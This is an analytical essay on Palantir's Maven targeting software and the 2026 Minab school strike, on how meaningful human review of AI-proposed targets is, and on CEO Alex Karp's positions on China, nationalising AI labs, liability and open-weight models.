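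The main official finding so far came in September 2026, when experts on a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack in Minab and Lamerd, where 22 civilians died on the same day. They concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The findings are not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected them, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. Central Command denies responsibility for Lamerd.

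Accounts differ on whether AI contributed. In March Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role. O'Connor summarises press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. Public information showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare new images with earlier ones had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target.

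If Semafor's sources are right, the AI did not pick out the school by itself, and a conscientious officer could have reviewed the target and still approved it. That would make human approval a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such disasters often begin with false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which merely copies existing procedures "can speed up that type of error". Software could also help prevent such errors, for example by warning staff when a building has changed since it went on the target list, but Lewis said that armed forces rarely ask for such features.

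Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also drastically cut back a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026). The school might have stayed on the target list even without Maven, and the unpublished inquiry is the most likely source of an answer.

### How much human approval is worth

Palantir maintains that people approve every target, and Pentagon policy requires human oversight of decisions to use force. UN experts have warned of the risks of AI targeting without human control. Feldstein worries about human control that is only nominal. He said the time operators have to check a proposed target is "exceedingly small", and that mistakes will follow.

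Palantir and Feldstein could both be right, because an officer can approve every target without having time to examine any of them properly. If a cell of 20 people, as in the Army exercises, had reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping, each target would have received about 29 minutes of one person's time. A staff of 2,000 could have spent 48 person-hours on each. The number of people who reviewed the first day's targets in Iran isn't public, and they had probably checked many of the targets in advance. But if the Pentagon uses Maven to cut staff as far as the exercises suggest it could, there will be less time to review each target.

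The Pentagon could settle much of the argument with its own records. The most useful records would show how long reviewers spent on each target, which sources they consulted and what share of Maven's proposals they rejected. A very low rejection rate could mean either that the proposals were good or that reviewers approved them with little scrutiny. To find out which, examiners could slip known false targets, including schools with outdated records, into the system and count how many the reviewers caught while working at wartime speed.

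Investigators would also need to compare civilian deaths per strike with the rate in earlier campaigns. Lewis thinks such follow-up matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because without it nobody can tell if the tools are making things better or worse.

The Pentagon has mostly refused to discuss the subject, citing operational security. One former senior defence official found that reason hard to take seriously because Hegseth was posting videos of strikes online. The same official denied that AI was running the war, but worried that Maven, as a program of record, could change from a system that proposes targets for people to review into one that commanders use to direct attacks.

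### Lobbying, personal ties and merit

Palantir has also sought this business in public. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, asked Congress for more Maven money when he testified in 2024, and he has published proposals for changing how the Pentagon buys technology. Companies must disclose their lobbying costs to the Senate, and election filings record political donations. These records can show what a company asked for and whom it paid, but not whether officials would otherwise have decided differently. Similarly, a larger Maven budget after Sankar's testimony doesn't prove that the testimony caused it.

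The suspicion of favouritism rests largely on personal ties. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that people should look closely at the links between technology magnates and the Trump administration. She said Thiel, Palantir's chairman, is "incredibly close to the vice president". The friendship gives Palantir access that most suppliers lack, though Burger did not claim that it had produced a particular contract.

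The Pentagon signed the $480 million and $99.8 million contracts under Joe Biden, and Karp backed Kamala Harris in 2024, so political ties to Trump don't explain why it chose Palantir in the first place. Under Trump, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the $480 million contract and ordered the move to a program of record. Katrina Manson, a journalist whose book on Project Maven draws on more than 200 interviews, said that these things were already happening but that the second Trump administration "wants to go a lot faster". Political ties might explain some of that speed.

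Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says Maven grew because "people like it". The results of the Army exercises and the early growth in users support her explanation. She thinks Maven spread so fast because it had little formal structure, and that it might have grown more slowly as a program of record. In her view, Palantir probably wanted the new status and will profit from it, although Maven didn't strictly need it.

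The recent user numbers are weaker evidence of merit. The Pentagon has been pushing Maven out to all its commands, and Mazol linked the doubling of users in 2026 to the war. Soldiers will use the system their headquarters has adopted, whether or not a rival's would serve them better. A better test of whether Palantir deserves the contracts would be a trial in which several companies' software worked on the same data and independent judges counted errors as well as minutes saved.

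## Karp's views on China, a pause and AI regulation

Karp wants the Pentagon to have systems like Maven quickly because he expects America's rivals to build their own. In August 2024 he told the New York Times that the United States would "very likely" have to fight China, Russia and Iran at the same time. He concluded that the Pentagon should keep developing autonomous weapons at full speed, according to Fortune (2024). In a CNBC interview of 10 June 2026, which *Alex Karp* (2026) transcribes, he called the Chinese Communist Party, the Russians and the Persians "exceedingly talented technical people" and spoke of advances in military technology "that really only America has".

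### A pause, if there were no adversaries

Karp has said that without adversaries he "would be very in favor of pausing this technology completely". The quotation comes from gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning*, an AI-written article of 13 March 2026 that relays a post on X. The article dates the post to May 2025, but Karp most likely made the remark on CNBC on 12 March 2026. In what appears to be the same interview, summarised in Particle.news' *Palantir's Karp Defends Risky AI, Touts Battlefield Role, Predicts Political Power Shift*, he called AI dangerous to society and gave national security as the only reason to press on.

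He told Fortune much the same that day, and the wording there is more reliable. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products* (Mathews, 2026) quotes him as favouring "very heavy" legal constraints "if we knew China and Russia and Iran wouldn't build them". He called it a fact that they would, so he said the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use such products.

The two remarks set different conditions. No treaty can rid America of adversaries, but one with good inspections could, at least in principle, show America that an adversary wasn't building a particular weapon. By Fortune's wording, Karp would then accept strict laws. He therefore disagrees with people who want to slow AI down mainly about whether such a treaty could work, and he seems to share much of their view of the danger.

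### How strong the race argument is

The claim that China will build AI weapons has good support. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied nearly 3,000 Chinese military contract notices for AI-related work. The winners included universities and private companies as well as state-owned arms makers. It is much less certain how well the resulting systems work. Bresnick (2024) read 64 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* and found that Chinese defence experts saw serious technical obstacles, including problems with military data. Both studies rely on material from before 2025, so China may have solved some of these problems since.

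Karp's statements imply that America is well ahead. On CNBC in March, he said that its enemies were "witnessing an ability to fight that they don't have", according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Insists He Doesn't Support Regime Change Wars*. That makes his argument against legal limits harder to defend, since a country with a long lead has room for some caution. He could reply that America got its lead by moving fast and would lose it by stopping. How quickly that would happen depends on how far behind China is, and he gives no estimate in his interviews.

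Rivals have also slowed arms races by agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles in 1972. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although neither government can easily check that the other complies. The worst precedent for such agreements is the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly broke on a huge scale.

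Targeting software is more like the biological weapons than the missiles, because a government could hide it in an ordinary office. Training a frontier model is easier to monitor, because it requires specialised chips in an enormous data centre that satellites can see and that uses as much electricity as a city. An agreement to slow the development of the most powerful models is therefore more realistic than a ban on AI weapons, and Karp's point about adversaries is a better argument against the ban than against the slowdown.

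### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

When Karp asked for "wide license" in March, he was commenting on a dispute that involved Palantir. Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. It had partnered with Palantir in 2024 to supply its model Claude to the Pentagon. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their restrictions and permit use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which strike without human approval.

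Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which threatened many of its business relationships, and Trump told the Pentagon to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic sued. The government signed a deal with OpenAI for classified work.

The parties disagree about how the quarrel started. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, alleged that Palantir had reported Anthropic for asking whether US forces had used Anthropic's models in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said it had discussed only routine technical matters with Palantir.

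Karp's position on domestic surveillance was close to Anthropic's. He told Mathews that he was "totally in favor" of limits on what domestic agencies may do with AI, and that Silicon Valley should form a consortium to set them. Schisgall (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO* that Karp said police use of such tools could gut constitutional rights even if it was legal. But he insisted that the Pentagon had no plans to use the products domestically. If that was true, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting a ban on domestic surveillance in the contract.

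Karp and Amodei disagreed mainly over the ban on fully autonomous weapons. Karp thinks a supplier shouldn't limit what the military may use against people trying to kill American troops. Amodei's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from making a deal with OpenAI instead.

Gioino (2026) pointed out that without Claude, Palantir would have to rebuild its platform around other models in the middle of its contracts, in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company was about*. Karp said on CNBC that Palantir's products would "probably be integrated with other large language models", according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

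### Whether Karp wants nationalisation

Karp has talked about nationalisation, meaning government ownership or control of the frontier labs, since at least March 2026. Reports conflict on whether he supports it. He first raised it in public at an a16z summit, in a talk the firm posted as *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026). He said that if Silicon Valley took away everyone's white-collar jobs and also "screwed" the military, the result would be "nationalization of our technology". He called this "the danger for our industry" because it might become the only thing the left and right agree on.

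Gizmodo took the speech as advice to comply fully with the government's demands. It noted that Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, had cited Harry Truman's order to nationalise the railways. Truman is an awkward example because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952, during the Korean War, that he could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress.

Half of Karp's warning is about jobs, and Palantir can be criticized on the same grounds as the labs. In August 2025 he said he wanted ten times the revenue with 3,600 people instead of 4,100, according to Fortune (2026).

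In June he went further and told CNBC that "nationalization is coming". Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time tax that would take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for a public fund. Karp said that in two years people would ask Sanders why he wanted only half. The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50% of AI* (2026) overstated this as a prediction of full nationalisation within two years. Karp's two-year forecast was about public opinion, and it applied only "if we keep going" as now. He didn't say whether or when Congress would act.

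Karp's remedy was to discuss AI outside party politics and be frank about who will lose from it. He had spent six months privately warning AI executives, which suggests he did not want the government to take over their companies. Trump was also talking about some form of public ownership at the time, so the idea had support well beyond the left.

Most of the confusion comes from another CNBC interview, on 17 September. Prior (2026), in *Palantir (NASDAQ: PLTR) CEO Alex Karp Says Major AI Firms May Skip IPOs*, quotes Karp as saying that "these businesses have to be nationalized" or their clients will sue. Prior leaves out the start of the sentence, "The view that I believe they have is", which appears in Tech Times UK's *Palantir CEO Asks 'How Can They Tell Me Not to Wear a Condom?'* (2026) and shows that Karp was describing someone else's opinion. The Swedish journalist Stenlund prints the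 whole sentence but still calls nationalisation Karp's "radical solution" in the headline of *Palantir-vd:ns radikala lösning* (2026).

By "they" Karp probably meant the labs, since he also imagined them going to the government and saying, "nationalize us, please!" On this evidence, he predicts nationalisation but fears it. In March and June he expected an angry public to force it on the labs, but by September he thought the labs might ask for it to escape lawsuits.

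Karp also concluded that OpenAI would never go public, Amir (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp reckons OpenAI will never IPO*. When the interviewer asked how a lab would describe its liability in an S-1, the document a company files before listing its shares, he replied that she was assuming there would be one. Despite the legal risk, Anthropic has filed an S-1, which it amended on 10 November 2026.

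### Liability or legislation

In September, Karp said he preferred to hold the labs legally responsible. "The first line of defense is you're liable for your own actions," he said. He argued that a company that builds something able to "destroy 10% of the world" should face civil and criminal liability, and he found it a "weird twist" that the labs were asking for regulation instead.

Karp was answering Amodei, who on 12 September had called for a slowdown in frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, while Trump dismissed fears of rogue AI as a "hoax". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block dangerous training, and labs would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger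 model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

One argument for such a law is that it would bind all the labs at once, whereas a lab that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Developers also keep finding behaviour they did not intend. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six "unexpected or concerning" cases from the previous six months. If models increasingly build their successors, a flaw could pass into the next generation before testers found it, and the waiting period would give them time to look.

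Liability is a poor substitute in the worst cases. A court can only act after the harm, and no company could compensate the victims of a disaster on the scale Karp describes. A lab's owners can lose no more than their investment, so the threat of being sued for far more barely adds to their caution. Karp has a better case for smaller harms. Courts can deal with a company that leaks a client's secrets, and the threat of damages gives every lab a reason to prevent leaks, even without detailed rules from a regulator. In September he did not separate these two kinds of liability. The lawsuits he expected from clients were about their data, and a contract that forbids a lab to train on that data would prevent many of them.

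Karp's principle would also burden his own industry less. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988, American military contractors have often been able to escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved its specifications. If a targeting error in Maven killed civilians, Palantir could probably try that defence, which is not available to a lab selling to ordinary businesses.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, has accused safety advocates of attempting a "coup". The word does not fit Amodei's plan, which asks Congress to pass a law giving the government the power to block training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. His charge is more serious because established labs can afford compliance costs that might keep new competitors out. Independent evaluators and a waiting period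 that also binds the leading labs would reduce that danger.

Karp's name was linked to the same phrase in November, when Mark (2026) shared a Reddit post in *Alex Karp on AI regulatory capture*. The post quotes Karp as saying that every client will sue if the labs are not nationalised. The wording is nearly the same as his on 17 September, so the quote probably came from that interview. Mark added that if taxpayers took on the labs' risks while private owners kept the profits, that would be another kind of capture.

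The objection to Amodei's plan that best fits Karp's thinking is that it could shrink the American lead over China. If Chinese labs are only months behind, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new generation could use up much of that lead unless China waited too.

In June, Karp said that Amodei "believes what he's saying". He described the labs' outlook as a "hyper religion of hyper optimism", a belief that they will solve every problem, including those they create.

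### Selling the alternative to the labs

Palantir gains if customers come to distrust the AI labs. On 1 July Karp told CNBC that businesses were paying for AI that gave them no value while the labs took their "alpha", his word for what gives a company its edge. He offered sovereign AI as the answer, in which Palantir runs an open-weight model on computers the customer controls. Palantir's software, which it calls the ontology, limits which data the model can access and what it can do with them. Karp claimed that the result could match a frontier model while the customer "controls the weights", meaning the model's parameters, according to the transcript *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026).

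He was promoting a new partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia at the time. Palantir followed the interview with a nine-point manifesto that included the line "controlling your weights is controlling your fate", as SmarterX reported.

Karp bases his claim that customers are "livid" on what they tell him in private, and he said many don't want to speak in public. Palantir's growing commercial revenue suggests that some of them want what he sells, but it doesn't show that the labs have stolen anyone's secrets.

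Palantir depends on the AI labs that Karp attacks. It has used Claude in its military work, and Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* describes it as both competing and cooperating with them. In reply, Karp admits his financial interest ("I'm profiting from this"). He also says that Palantir is "agnostic" and lets customers switch between models, including the labs' closed ones if customers get satisfactory answers about their data. He considers language models crucial but says that most of the value, for at least the next seven years, will come from putting them to use.

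These replies are consistent with each other, and a company can fairly criticise its suppliers. But the last one implies, though Karp doesn't say so, that if America's military advantage lies mainly in software like Palantir's, slowing the training of new frontier models for a few months would do the armed forces little harm, because Palantir could keep improving Maven with the models it already has.

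Karp has mixed commercial interests in policy on the labs. A slowdown at the frontier would give open-weight models time to catch up, which would help sovereign AI, but it would also delay the better models that Palantir builds on. He has a clear commercial interest in opposing a ban on open weights, because it would remove the basis of the product he is selling.

### Open-weight models and China

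On 27 July Karp urged the Trump administration not to ban open models and said that Europe had "regulated itself out of business" (Moriarty, 2026, *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path, urges Trump admin*). Europe is a weak example of this because the EU's AI Act took effect only in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began a year later, when American labs were already far ahead. Older data rules may have held European companies back, but so did scarcer capital. The Act also exempts military systems, so we can't learn from it whether regulation would weaken an army.

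The plea for open models is harder to reconcile with his views on China, because the best of these models are Chinese. American companies use them mainly because they are cheap. Axios reported in July that Coinbase had kept its AI costs flat by using Chinese models and that the coding company Cursor had built its latest model on one from Moonshot AI. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called the trend a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

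Karp could accept all of this and still defend open weights. In July, the CNBC interviewer described his product as needing a secure, "American born" open model, but Karp mentioned only "an open model" in his answer. He did not say whether "agnostic" covers Chinese models. Axios also noted that the White House was then asking Anthropic and OpenAI to limit or delay their strongest models. Adding a ban on American open models would leave businesses with fewer alternatives to Chinese ones, which is a good argument for Karp's side.

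But if Palantir's customers can use only American open models, they start with weaker models, and Palantir's software has to close a larger gap to match frontier models.

American open models create a different problem for Karp. In the July interview he mocked labs that call their technology dangerous yet "can give it to all your adversaries" but not to the Pentagon. Releasing a model's weights gives the model to every adversary, including the Chinese army, and nobody can take it back. Karp would presumably answer that the weights matter less than the software around them, which Palantir keeps to itself. That may be true of today's models. But if a future model could help design a biological weapon, a hostile group would need only the weights and some computers, not Palantir's software.
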